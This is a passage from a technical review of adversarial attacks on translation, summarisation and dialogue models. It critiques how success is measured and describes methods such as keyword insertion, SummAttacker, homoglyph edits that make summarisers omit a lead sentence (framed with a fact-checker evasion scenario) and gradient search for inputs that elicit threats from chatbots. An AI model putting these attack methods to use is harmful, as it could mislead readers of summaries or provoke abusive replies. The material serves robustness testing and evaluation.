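Michel and colleagues also report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78 out of 100. This does not justify using 78 as a pass mark, because it doesn't show what share of the edits scoring above 78 are faithful. Changing "helps" to "harms" in a long sentence can reverse its meaning, yet chrF stays high because very few characters change.

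They then compared three ways of choosing three replacement words. The first allowed any word, the second only the ten nearest neighbours in the translator's embedding space, and the third only misspellings made by swapping letters inside the word or, failing that, repeating its last letter. These are the results for a transformer that translates French word pieces into English:

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Relative fall in output | Sum |
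|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Misspellings | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.06 |

The unrestricted attack damaged the translation the most, but it failed because it damaged the source slightly more than the translation. Across all the models and languages in the study, only the misspellings consistently had an average score above 1. In one case, misspelling three words in a sentence about filing lawsuits reduced the whole translation to "de plus."

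This ranking partly reflects the choice of score. Misspelled words score well on chrF because they keep most of their characters, and Michel and colleagues acknowledge that METEOR gave the nearest neighbours higher source similarity in Czech and German. ChrF scores also correlated least with the annotators' judgements on the misspellings, at only 0.383.

The score can also fail to reflect an error in the output. Michel and colleagues give an example of a failed attack that added two misspellings to the French for "It was in July 1969", with a relative fall in score of zero. But the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", which leaves out the month.

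Another difficulty is that the criterion adds a score in one language to a score in another. *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (Merkhofer, Henderson et al., 2022) compared two versions of a headline about prostate cancer in four languages. The chrF between the two versions was 0.96 in Czech, 0.89 in English, 0.48 in German and 0.24 in Chinese, although their meaning was nearly the same in every language. An attack can therefore appear to succeed because a similar change in meaning lowers chrF more in the output language than in the input language.

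To correct for this, Merkhofer and colleagues drew matching random pairs of text from parallel news articles and converted every score to the English score that was equally rare among those pairs. They tested eight translation systems, trying each system's edits on the other seven, for 56 combinations in all. Converting the scores cut the number of combinations in which the edits passed on average from 31 to 16, and from 9 to 2 when the attacker had no human reference translations.

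They also ran TextAttack's black-box version of Seq2Sick, which tries to change every word of the output. By the converted scores, it passed on 30% of sentences when it had reference translations and on 34% when it didn't. Their own attack, which picks from up to 1,000 paraphrases of each sentence, passed on about 65%. In one case, it added only a stray "'s" to a long sentence about *The New York Times*, and one German system translated the result as "The Times is an American actress". The source similarity was 0.99 and the relative fall 0.89, so this attack passes by a wide margin, and a human reader would surely also judge it a success.

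### An audit of keyword attacks

Wu and colleagues checked how often keyword attacks change the source in a way that justifies the new output. They ran several attacks with 1,418 news sentences on an English-to-Chinese translation transformer. Some attacks had to insert a word into the translation, and others had to remove one.

They used a bilingual dictionary to find the invalid cases. An insertion is invalid if the edited source contains a dictionary translation of the keyword and the original contained none. For example, if the edit adds "sleeping" to the English source, the Chinese word for sleeping belongs in the translation. A removal is invalid if the edit deleted the source word that the missing word translates.

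The last column below is the reported success rate multiplied by the share of successes that passed this check. TextFooler is a word-substitution attack designed for classifiers. Wu and colleagues adapted it to use the translator's gradients. "Random" means replacing 30% of the tokens at random.

| Goal | Attack | Reported success | Invalid share | Success left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word | Seq2Sick | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33% |
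| Insert a word | TextFooler | 0.85% | 25.00% | 0.6% |
| Remove a word | TextFooler | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33% |
| Remove a word | Random | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19% |
| Remove a word | Targeted Flips | 45.59% | 67.71% | 15% |

Seq2Sick's true success rate on this translator was therefore about 33%, far below the 100% that Cheng and colleagues reported for one keyword on an older model. The removal attacks did worse, with over 60% of their apparent successes invalid. This is unsurprising, because the easiest way to remove a word from a translation is to remove it from the source.

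Random replacement, which requires no search, removed the chosen word more often than Targeted Flips did. It also changed many more tokens, so this doesn't make it a better attack, but the result shows that random edits alone can remove the word around 50% of the time.

The 33% figure for Seq2Sick is probably still too high, because a dictionary check catches only the equivalents the dictionary lists. In the North Korean example, a dictionary might list "apprehend" as a translation of the word for "arrest", but it is less likely to list "detective" under "police". The check would also have to reduce "apprehended" to its base form before looking it up. A phrase such as "took into custody" could justify "arrest" without containing any word from the list.

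Removal has a similar problem. If the translator replaces one correct word with another, the original word is gone and the source word is still there, so the case passes the check even though the translation is correct. The check can also reject real errors, for instance when a listed word appears in the source in an unrelated sense, but its failure to recognize correct alternatives probably matters more.

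The audit covers one language pair and a few attacks, so its 44% should not serve as a standard discount for other results. The invalid share could be lower or higher for the attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues that inserted "guerre" (war) into 99.3% of French translations. In their example, Seq2Sick's "rescue Programs" edit shows the problem, and they note that Seq2Sick's changes relate more closely to the keyword than their own do, but they did not count such cases for either method. In November 2024, after the audit, they still described attacks that insert or remove keywords as preserving the meaning of the source.

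### Protecting the word under attack

Wu and colleagues then proposed a setting that rules out most of these invalid cases. The tester picks a source word, such as "working", that the model translates correctly before the attack. The attack may change any word except this one. It succeeds only if none of the word's dictionary translations appear in the output.

A successful attack must remove every possible translation of the protected word from the output, because the edit can change the word's sense. For example, "working" can mean having a job or functioning, and Chinese uses different words for these. If the edit changes the context from an employee to a machine, the translator should switch words, and this should not count as a successful attack. The edited sentence must also be fluent and meaningful, since a word in an incoherent sentence may have no correct translation.

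In this setting, they compared the older attacks with their own method, TWGA, which learns a distribution over replacement tokens. They used 2,263 cases from the news sentences and 53,834 from a larger set of shorter web sentences. The last column comes from a separate test in which people rated edited news sentences as meaningless, mediocre or meaningful.

| Attack | Success, news | Success, larger set | Rated meaningful |
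|---|---|---|---|
| TWGA | 72.91% | 57.87% | 34% |
| Seq2Sick | 47.19% | 42.44% | 21% |
| Targeted Flips | 34.47% | not tested | 26% |
| TextFooler | 32.79% | not tested | 30% |
| Random | 10.60% | 8.24% | not tested |

Random replacement's success rate fell from 53.89% in the old setting to 10.60% in this one. The two rates come from different sets of cases, but the drop suggests that most of its earlier successes came from overwriting the source word. TWGA's 72.91% in this setting is therefore much stronger evidence of a weakness in the translator than TextFooler's 84.64% in the old one. On a recurrent model, TWGA reached 82.82%.

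Sentence quality is a more serious limitation. Readers rated 34% of TWGA's edited sentences meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. If those shares held for all its successes on the news set, TWGA would have succeeded with a meaningful sentence in about 25% of cases, or in about 69% if mediocre sentences also count. The sample consisted of 100 sentences that all four search methods had attacked successfully. These may have been unusually easy to attack, so the true shares could differ.

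An edited sentence may be meaningful but mean something quite different from the original. That matters less here than under the criterion of Michel and colleagues, because the test concerns only the protected word. It would matter a great deal to a press officer who has to publish an accurate statement but wants a summary of it to leave out a product recall.

TWGA removes a correct translation, but the translator may put anything in its place, so these results also don't show how often an attacker can insert a chosen word that the edited source doesn't justify. For valid insertion, the best figure from this work is still the 33% that remained after the audit of Seq2Sick. A corrected insertion test would need to ban the keyword's equivalents from the edited source, and someone would then need to check the successful attacks for near-synonyms.

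### Similarity scores and synonym lists

Most attack papers give a sentence-embedding score as evidence that the edit kept the meaning. An encoder turns the original and edited sentences into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity. Sadrizadeh and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder, and many attacks on classifiers also use it.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested whether this encoder can tell good replacements from bad ones. They took news texts that TextFooler had attacked and replaced one to ten of the same words with synonyms, antonyms or random words. Antonyms gave almost the same similarity scores as synonyms. With random common words, similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower. These scores covered only the words near each change,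 and comparing whole texts gave even higher scores.

Changing one word in a 27-token sentence hardly moves its vector, whatever the new word means. Seq2Sick's edits scored an average similarity of 0.92 when the target was the model's second choice of word, but the edited source could still already contain the attacker's keyword.

Describing replacements as synonyms is also weak evidence that they preserve the meaning of the input. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements by an attack that takes its synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Only 20% matched the sense of the original word, while 75% were synonyms of another sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". Lists of nearest neighbours in an embedding space were worse. Of 30 candidates, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and about one was a synonym in the wrong sense. Some of the remaining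 candidates may be acceptable, since Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge them. A tester should still read a sample of the replacements before accepting that they are synonyms.

A stricter threshold can improve the edits, but far fewer attacks then succeed. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of a text. The average was 3.28, below the 4 that Morris and colleagues considered a pass. They then raised the minimum similarity to 0.98 for sentences and 0.90 for words and added a grammar checker. The ratings rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate on film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. It fell by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets.

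These were attacks on classifiers, so the size of the drop may not apply to text generators. The study also shows that loose limits can make a search method look better than it is. TextFooler had reported higher success than an older attack based on a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones, although it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

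The wording of the question put to human raters also matters. Morris and colleagues argue that people asked to rate "similarity" may give a high score to two sentences that differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. They recommend asking raters directly whether the changes preserve the meaning.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports that 378 people assigned the original label to 88.78% of unedited texts but only 71.86% of attacked ones, so the edits had probably changed what many of the texts expressed. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a competition for attacks on classifiers, manual scoring found that only 11% of the edited texts kept their meaning, far fewer than the automatic score suggested. One edit turned a "professional athlete" into a "professional maid". The automatic score, BLEURT, was averaged over sentences, so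 one false sentence in a long text barely lowered it. The same problem would arise when testing a summariser on full articles.

Researchers still rely on these scores. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla-language models, uses an embedding threshold but notes that this can overestimate how well short texts keep their meaning, and that no human has checked the edits. *RL-ATTACK* (November 2026) uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to measure how well meaning is preserved. *SPARTA* (2025) supplements a similarity threshold with scores from a language model, but notes that the reliability of such scores is an open question. Asking a strong language model whether the edited input supports the new output is probably a better first check than cosine similarity, provided someone also reads a sample.

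### Fluency and sentiment as evidence

Perplexity can help show whether an edit looks odd, but not whether it kept the meaning. "Policeman harms protesters" is about as fluent as "Policeman helps protesters" but means something different, so a translation model that translates either one correctly has made no mistake.

To argue that their edits kept the meaning of the source, Cheng and colleagues ran 500 news sentences through an online sentiment classifier and found that the attack changed the label of only 11 (2.2%). But most edits to a news report don't change its sentiment. A food shortage in North Korea and an arrest by northern detectives are both bad news, and the classifier could label them both negative. A sentiment check is appropriate when the attacker's goal is to change the sentiment of the output, because the source's sentiment then has to stay the same.

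### Averages and repeated successes

Even a sound similarity measure can mislead if each attack's average covers different sentences. Sadrizadeh and colleagues averaged similarity for their keyword attack over successful attempts only, which penalises a method for succeeding on hard sentences. Suppose attack A succeeds on 50 easy sentences with a similarity of 0.95 and on 40 hard ones with 0.75, while attack B succeeds only on the 50 easy ones, with 0.92. B's average is 0.92 and A's is 0.86, although A made smaller changes to the easy sentences. The fair comparison uses only the sentences on which both attacks succeeded, as Wu and colleagues did for their human ratings.

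Averaging similarity over every sentence can hide successful edits that change the source's meaning, since failed attempts may pull the average up. Sadrizadeh and colleagues reported averages over all sentences and over successful attacks only for TransFool, their attack that makes translations worse, and its scores were about the same either way. The successful edits from Seq2Sick and the nearest-neighbour attack kept neither the meaning nor the fluency of the source, and they call these edits invalid.

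The average of $S$ can mislead in the same way. One attack by Merkhofer and colleagues chose each edit for its average effect on all eight translators. When it had reference translations, its mean score was above 1 on every translator, but it succeeded on only 21% of individual sentences. On 68% it found no usable edit, and on the other 11% it damaged the source more than the translation.

Counting the same weakness more than once can also inflate an attack's success rate. Wu and colleagues took up to three target words from each news sentence, so their 2,263 cases come from at most 1,418 sentences. If one odd replacement breaks the translation of all three words, it counts as three successes. A search can also inflate the rate by finding many edits that lead to the same output, so some dialogue researchers count only distinct successes.

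### Checking a claimed success rate

- Read the exact test for success. For a keyword attack, it may require only that the word appears somewhere in the output.
- Look at 20 or more edited inputs, chosen at random. For insertion, search them for the keyword and anything close to it in meaning. For removal, make sure the source word is still there.
- Multiply the rate by the share of successes that are valid.
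- Compare the result with the model's output for unedited inputs and for random edits of the same size.
- Find out what the human raters had to judge: kept meaning, similarity or only fluency.
- Check that the denominator includes every attempted input, and count repeated successes on one input once.

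## Testing a summariser

Unlike a translation, a summary leaves out most of its source. In CNN/DailyMail, a widely used collection of news stories, the average article has 33 sentences and the average summary fewer than four. Most edits to such an article therefore affect something the summary would not have mentioned.

In *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) had the language model Llama 2 summarise articles after paraphrasing either the sentences most similar to a human-written summary or the same number of other sentences. They scored the model's summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with a human-written reference. On CNN/DailyMail, paraphrasing the most similar sentences lowered the score by 7.1%, compared with 1.6% for the other sentences.

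An attacker has to find the few words or sentences that the summary depends on, but can then remove a fact without leaving a visible gap, because every summary omits something. A tester should record separately whether an edit degrades the summary in general, suppresses a particular fact, or inserts content that the attacker chose, because a drop in ROUGE doesn't show which of these happened.

### Replacing the word with the most attention

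Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, present SummAttacker, a white-box attack that tries to degrade BART's summaries. It replaces words in the input so that the reference summary $y$ becomes less probable:

1. Choose the word. SummAttacker finds the input token with the highest cross-attention weight at any decoding step and attacks the word that contains it, unless that word is the name of a person or place.
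2. List substitutes. BART predicts which words would fit in that position, and SummAttacker takes the ten best. If the original word has several tokens, it tries combinations of predicted tokens and keeps the ten with the lowest perplexity. It also filters out antonyms and very common words such as "the".
3. Pick one. SummAttacker computes the gradient $g$ of $\log p(y \mid x)$ with respect to the original word's embedding $e(w_i)$. From the set of candidates $V_K$, it picks the word whose embedding lies most nearly in the opposite direction:

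$$w' = \arg\max_{w \in V_K} \cos\big(e(w) - e(w_i),\, -g\big)$$

The cosine measures only direction, whereas HotFlip's estimate also depends on how far the embedding moves. Suppose one candidate moves the embedding by 0.5 with a cosine of 0.6, and another moves it by 2.0 with a cosine of 0.3. For a gradient of length 1, the estimated rise in the loss is 0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second, but SummAttacker picks the first. Someone reimplementing the attack could instead run the model on all ten candidates to measure the actual change in the loss, which would take little extra computation.

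Attention is also only a rough guide to a word's influence. BART computes separate attention weights in each layer, and a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the output much. Deleting each word in turn, as many black-box attacks do, would test influence more directly but take longer.

On Gigaword, SummAttacker changed one word per input. Chen and colleagues describe this as 1% of the tokens and give an average input length of 70 words, although Cheng and colleagues counted about 30 words in their inputs. On CNN/DailyMail, SummAttacker changed 5% of the tokens, or about 35 words in a 700-word article.

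On Gigaword, the one-word attack lowered ROUGE-1 from 40.56 to 36.55 for a model trained with SSTIA, a data-augmentation method. On CNN/DailyMail, the attack lowered the average of three ROUGE scores from 35.69 to 28.36 for a model trained with R3F, a method intended to make text generators more robust. BART with ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.23 ROUGE-1 on the attacked Gigaword inputs and 36.45 on the attacked CNN/DailyMail articles. Lewis and colleagues reported 44.16 for BART on unedited CNN/DailyMail articles, so the attack probably lowered its score on that dataset by seven or eight points.

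Some of these losses come from harmless changes to the summary. In one Gigaword example, the reference is "philippine president hospitalized may need heart surgery". The SSTIA model first wrote "philippine president may need heart surgery". After SummAttacker changed "spokesman" to "spokesperson" in the input, the model wrote "ramos may need heart surgery", which is still correct because Fidel Ramos was the president. By our calculation, the summary's ROUGE-1 score fell from 92 to 67.

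Other examples contain real errors. When SummAttacker changed "attorney" to "barrister", BART ended its summary with the fragment "defense barris". In a report on a fire near Sun Valley, changing "wildfire" to "bonfire" made the SSTIA model write that winds were pushing a bonfire towards a "california ski resort". The word "bonfire" matches the edited source, but "california" is an error because Sun Valley is in Idaho.

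Chen and colleagues did not replace the same words with random synonyms, so we can't tell how much the gradient contributed to the drop in scores. They did find that all the models scored lower when SummAttacker could choose from more candidates. This may be because it could then use the gradient to find more damaging words, but a longer list also includes words that fit the sentence less well.

### A government is not a party

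In one example, the input sentence says that Barack Obama asks voters to support "his government's economic policies" shortly before midterm elections. BART summarised this as "obama says voters should back his economic policies". After SummAttacker changed "government" to "party", the summary became "obama urges voters to back gop economic policies". GOP is a nickname for the Republican Party, so the new summary wrongly says that Obama, a Democrat, urges voters to back his opponents' policies.

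Chen and colleagues call this a synonym substitution, but a government and a party are different things, which matters just before an election. BART's substitutes fit the context but need not mean the same as the original words, and an antonym filter would not catch this pair. The edit therefore does not strictly preserve the meaning. The attack is still valid, because the edited sentence doesn't justify "gop" either. A correct summary would say that Obama urged voters to back his own party's policies.

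The human evaluation doesn't show how often SummAttacker changes the meaning. Three PhD students rated 100 original and 100 attacked texts from 1 to 5 for "semantic and grammar correctness". On Gigaword, the semantic score fell from 4.4 to 4.1 and the grammar score from 4.7 to 4.5. On CNN/DailyMail, they fell from 4.4 to 4.0 and from 4.6 to 4.2. The originals also received semantic scores below 5, so the students seem to have judged whether each text made sense by itself, as the "party" sentence does, not whether it matched its original. Chen and colleagues also report similarities of 0.96 and 0.94 from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Chiang and Lee found could hardly distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

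### Why one word can do this

Chen and colleagues examined 50 summaries that the attack had made worse and found that the substitutes were on average four times rarer than the words they replaced. They conclude that BART handles uncommon words poorly. This is plausible, but they did not report the same figure for harmless substitutes. Those may be just as rare, because news writers tend to use common words and almost any replacement will be rarer.

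When an unexpected word appeared in a summary, it was usually one that often occurred alongside the substitute in the training data. "Party" and "gop" occur together six times as often as "government" and "gop". BART seems to have produced "gop" because of this association, without using the rest of the sentence to work out which party Obama leads. An attacker could look for such pairs deliberately, but SummAttacker only tries to make the reference summary less probable, so nobody chose "gop" in advance.

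Chen and colleagues also compared the decoder's internal vectors for 20 original inputs with those for the attacked versions. The average distance between the paired vectors grew from 1.8 in the first decoder layer to 2.5 in the last. They relate this to error accumulation, in which one wrong output word leads to others. However, they measured the change across layers, not across output words, where error accumulation happens. The vectors may also be longer in the last layer, which would increase the distance even if the relative difference between them stayed the same. The measurement therefore only weakly supports their explanation, although they used it to design a training method against the attack.

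### Paraphrasing whole sentences

In *Summarization Attack via Paraphrasing*, Li and Liu (2023) argue that replacing words rarely affects summarisers because these models work with information from whole sentences. Their attack on PEGASUS deletes each sentence in turn and measures how much ROUGE falls. It then paraphrases the most important 20% of sentences, up to five.

They tested it on 1,000 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories with one-sentence summaries. As alternatives to paraphrasing, they deleted the selected sentences or translated them into German and back:

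| Treatment of the selected sentences | Fall in ROUGE | Similarity to the original sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 18.4 | 72.8 |
| Delete | 17.8 | not applicable |
| Translate and translate back | 14.3 | 75.8 |

Paraphrasing did slightly more damage than deletion, though it should have done much less if the paraphrases had kept the content. Either PEGASUS could not use the reworded sentences or the paraphrasing tool had removed important information from them. The fairly low similarity makes the loss of information a serious possibility. Choosing the right sentences mattered more than whether they were then paraphrased or deleted. When Li and Liu chose sentences with tf-idf, a simple measure of how distinctive a text's words are, paraphrasing lowered ROUGE by 13.3 and deletion by 13.2.

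The test articles also came from XSum's training set. If PEGASUS had already been trained on these articles and their reference summaries, it may have partly memorised them. Its scores on the unedited articles would then be unusually high, and any rewording could cause an unusually large drop.

Askari and colleagues found a much smaller effect with paraphrases that stayed closer to the originals. Fine-tuned PEGASUS lost 3.0% of its ROUGE-1 score on XSum and BART lost 3.1%. Li and Liu's drop of 18.4 points is a loss of at least 18.4%, since ROUGE can't exceed 100. Askari and colleagues usually paraphrased only one sentence per XSum article, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because paraphrasing three only raised Llama 2's loss from 2.5% to 3.1%.

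On CNN/DailyMail, the losses were larger, at 13.0% for BART and 14.1% for PEGASUS. Summaries in this collection often reuse the article's wording, so rewording the article can lower ROUGE even if the summary reports the same facts. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, fell by less than 1%. But BERTScore varies little, so this small drop doesn't prove that the summaries were equally good. In the SummAttacker results for attacked CNN/DailyMail articles, two models that are 5.7 points apart on ROUGE-1 are only 1.7 points apart on BERTScore.

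Li and Liu did not test word substitution, so they have no direct evidence for their claim that it rarely works. SummAttacker's results contradict the claim for single-sentence inputs, where changing one word noticeably lowered the average score. For full articles, the claim and the results are easier to reconcile. Random word changes probably do little because most fall in sentences the model doesn't use, and SummAttacker needed about 35 well-chosen changes. Li and Liu's paraphrases were also large edits, changing around four of the 19 sentences in an average XSum article. A fair comparison would use the same model, articles and number of changed words for both attacks.

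### Getting a sentence left out

Summarisers tend to draw on the opening sentences of a document, which is called lead bias. This makes sense for news, where reporters put the most important facts first. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, used lead bias to decide where to attack. They gave each model several documents on the same topic and tried to make its summary leave out the first document's opening sentences.

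The researchers tried eleven changes on news articles (MultiNews) and scientific abstracts (Multi-XScience). None of the changes requires access to the model's weights. For changes to characters and words, they used tf-idf to find important words in the first two or three sentences, kept those that also appeared in the summary, and then misspelled, deleted or replaced them. Other changes paraphrased or moved a whole sentence, or moved the first document to the end.

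The table shows the percentage of summaries for MultiNews that still contained the lead sentence. The homoglyphs are look-alike characters, as in *Bad Characters*.

| Change | BART | T5 | PEGASUS | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 83 | 83 | 93 | 91 | 95 |
| Delete a character | 17 | 21 | 24 | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Replace a character with a homoglyph | 14 | 19 | 20 | 81 | 87 | 83 |
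| Replace a word with a synonym | 36 | 44 | 39 | 87 | 90 | 89 |
| Write a word in homoglyphs | 16 | 18 | 18 | 37 | 65 | 33 |
| Paraphrase the sentence | 14 | 27 | 25 | 84 | 88 | 76 |
| Move the sentence to the end | 20 | 15 | 12 | 29 | 35 | 16 |
| Move the document to the end | 11 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 19 | 12 |

The three encoder-decoders were sensitive to every change. Substituting a synonym more than halved PEGASUS's rate, which is further evidence against Li and Liu's claim about word substitution. Typing errors and synonyms had little effect on the chatbots, but moving the text affected them almost as much as it affected the older models. Results on the scientific abstracts were similar. For instance, deleting a character reduced BART's rate from 73% to 22%.

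In one example, a news report on the 2018 World Cup begins with a request that residents of Samara, Russia, shower in pairs to save water for visiting fans. Replacing a letter in "save" with a homoglyph made the summariser omit this request. The new summary correctly reported that the city had increased its water supply. A factual consistency score, which measures whether the source supports each statement in the summary, would not reflect the omission.

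Thota and Nilizadeh describe an attacker who publishes fabricated news in several foreign outlets and alters the text so that a fact-checker's automatic summaries leave out the false claim. The fact-checker never sees the claim, so doesn't debunk it. A press officer who wanted to hide a product recall could use the same method on the sentence that announces it.

Moving that sentence to the end would be simpler and might also work on newer systems, but it is hard to call that an adversarial attack. Writers signal importance through order, so a summary that omits a point made in the last line may be reasonable. Replacing a word in the opening sentence with a synonym, or a character with a homoglyph, does not justify omitting the sentence.

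Thota and Nilizadeh don't define how closely a summary had to match a sentence for that sentence to count as "present", and the inclusion rates depend on this. If a chatbot correctly read a word written in homoglyphs and printed it in ordinary letters, their measure may have counted the sentence as missing. This could explain part of the fall in GPT-3.5's inclusion rate to 37%.

The tests also altered only lead sentences. Lead bias explains why these sentences were in the original summary, but damaged words might make a model drop a sentence from any position. To separate the two effects, a tester should make the same changes to later sentences that also appeared in the original summary.

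Their ROUGE scores raise a more serious doubt. BART's ROUGE-1 on MultiNews fell from 0.325 to 0.172 after a character deletion, which would mean that the attack degraded the whole summary as well as suppressing one sentence. But the paper also separately scores the summaries that kept the altered sentence, and these scores are lower than the overall ones by exactly 0.03 for every character and word change and by exactly 0.12 for every sentence and document change. This is true of all 66 pairs of scores, across three models and two datasets. Independent measurements would not differ by such regular amounts, so we would not rely on these scores, and we are less confident in the inclusion rates too.

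Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, use the same eleven changes to detect summarisers poisoned during training. Their score is the rise in the share of omitted lead sentences divided by the share omitted from unaltered text. Clean models averaged 3.0, meaning they omitted altered sentences about four times as often as unaltered ones. Poisoned models scored between 8.2 and 10.9, and a threshold of 7.5 separated the two groups perfectly. They tested nine models, including BART, T5, PEGASUS and newer decoder-only models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

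This score depends heavily on how often a model omits lead sentences from normal text. BART omitted 12.6% of them in the 2024 MultiNews test. A poisoned model with the same starting rate would score at most 6.9 even if it omitted every altered sentence, so the audit would miss it.

Position still has a modest measured effect on newer models. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three articles about abortion, with each set in all six possible orders. An article's BERTScore with the summary was 0.02 to 0.04 higher when the article came first. Differences in word overlap and factual consistency were not statistically significant. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that language models' summaries were on average slightly more similar to the beginning of a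 text than to the middle or end, but clearly favoured the beginning in only about 4% to 8% of cases. Neither study altered words to suppress a sentence, so neither shows whether the attacks from 2024 would still work.

### Putting chosen content in

There is much less evidence that small edits can make a modern summariser write what an attacker wants. Seq2Sick reports high success rates at forcing keywords into summaries, but it tested a recurrent model and did not check that the attacks were valid. In 2024, Thota and Nilizadeh did get summaries with reversed sentiment or toxic content, but only by poisoning the training data.

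Changing a person's name in the input can also alter what the summary says about them. *AdvSumm* (2025) gives an example of such a change causing a summariser to produce a biased and unfaithful summary. SummAttacker leaves personal names alone because changing one changes the facts. A tester who does change names should expect the new name in the summary and count only other unsupported changes as errors.

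People who contribute to a text honestly can influence its summary without an adversarial search. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) expect meeting participants to speak early, repeat themselves and use phrases such as "key takeaway" so that an AI notetaker records their points, but they don't measure how well this works. A participant might say that a supply problem was the main cause of a delay. A summary that attributes this view to the speaker is accurate, but if it presents the view as the meeting's conclusion when others disagreed, the speaker has got a false statement into the record.

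## Testing a dialogue model

A chatbot can answer most remarks in many acceptable ways, so a reply that differs from the reference reply may be just as good. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation*, report BLEU scores of only 8 to 18 for BART and T5 chatbots that were not under attack. A drop from such low scores is weak evidence that the replies got worse.

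Earlier turns in a conversation also dilute an edit, because the model usually reads them together with the latest message and an attacker can change only the latest message. If a ten-word message follows 60 words of conversation, replacing one word changes a tenth of the message but only a seventieth of the input. Li and colleagues call this the main difficulty in attacking dialogue models, but they did not measure it. A tester could measure it by making the same edit with and without the earlier turns.

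The content of a reply usually matters most. A threat from a support bot is a failure regardless of the reference reply or the user's message. An attacker who wants to elicit a threat can therefore search all possible inputs without preserving the meaning of any particular one. The meaning of the edited message does matter when someone claims that a harmless remark provoked the abuse, because the edit may have made the remark abusive too.

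### Searching for any input that produces a given sentence

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, asked whether any input could make a model generate a particular harmful sentence. They wrote 200 insults, threats, commands and refusals to help, then extended the list to 1,000 by adding openings such as "oh" and "well". They attacked LSTM encoder-decoders trained on technical support chats (Ubuntu), telephone conversations (Switchboard) or film subtitles (OpenSubtitles). The models read only the previous sentence, so earlier turns could not weaken the input's effect.

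For a target sentence $y$ of $m$ tokens, the search minimises

$$L(x;y) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is the input's average negative log-probability per word under a language model. With $\lambda = 1$ the search prefers inputs that a user might plausibly type, and with $\lambda = 0$ it accepts any string of words.

The search method, gibbs-enum, starts from a random input and works through it one position at a time. At each position, it uses the gradient to shortlist 100 words, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best. It makes up to 50 passes over the input, stopping early if a full pass brings no improvement. He and Glass repeated the search from ten starting points. They had first tried optimising continuous vectors, but this produced none of the target sentences once the vectors were rounded to real words.

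They counted three kinds of "hit":

- In a greedy hit, the model produces the exact sentence under greedy decoding.
- In an average hit, the sentence's average log-probability per word is above the model's average for real replies in the test data.
- In a minimum hit, every word in the sentence is above that threshold.

The table gives the share of the 1,000 harmful sentences that they hit on the models with attention. "Plausible" means that the language model also had to give the input at least as high a probability per word as average test text.

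| Training data | Greedy | Minimum | Average | Minimum, plausible input | Average, plausible input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 10.2% | 49.2% |
| Switchboard | 0% | 0.1% | 20.8% | 0% | 19.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.6% | 29.4% | 73.5% | 9.8% | 60.8% |

Only the greedy column shows what a user would see. For the Ubuntu model, the threshold was a log-probability of −3.93, or about 2% per word. A four-word threat plus the end-of-sentence token could therefore count as a hit with a total probability of about one in 340 million. Real replies can be just as improbable, because each is one of a huge number of possible replies. The average and minimum hits therefore show that the model does not rank these harmful sentences below proper ones, but not that it is likely to generate them.

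The zeros for greedy decoding are good evidence of robustness, though not proof. As a control, He and Glass searched for inputs that would produce each of 500 ordinary replies the Ubuntu models had already given. They found an input for 82.8% of the replies on the model with attention and 65% on the model without it, so the search can miss inputs that exist. Greedy decoding also tends to produce bland replies such as "I don't know", which protect against threats but make the chatbot dull.

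The OpenSubtitles model produced some of the sentences under greedy decoding, probably because film dialogue is full of abuse. The inputs that worked were jumbles of words that nobody would type. Plausible inputs are more worrying. For example, an input ending "how to change the password" made "what is your password" a minimum hit on an Ubuntu model.

Removing the harmful sentences from the training data would not have been enough, because more than 70% of the Ubuntu sentences with a minimum hit from a plausible input did not appear in that data. He and Glass trace one death threat to the model combining users' talk of "killing" computer processes with other common phrases. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) uses gibbs-enum to find inputs that trigger harmful replies, then trains the model to avoid those replies.

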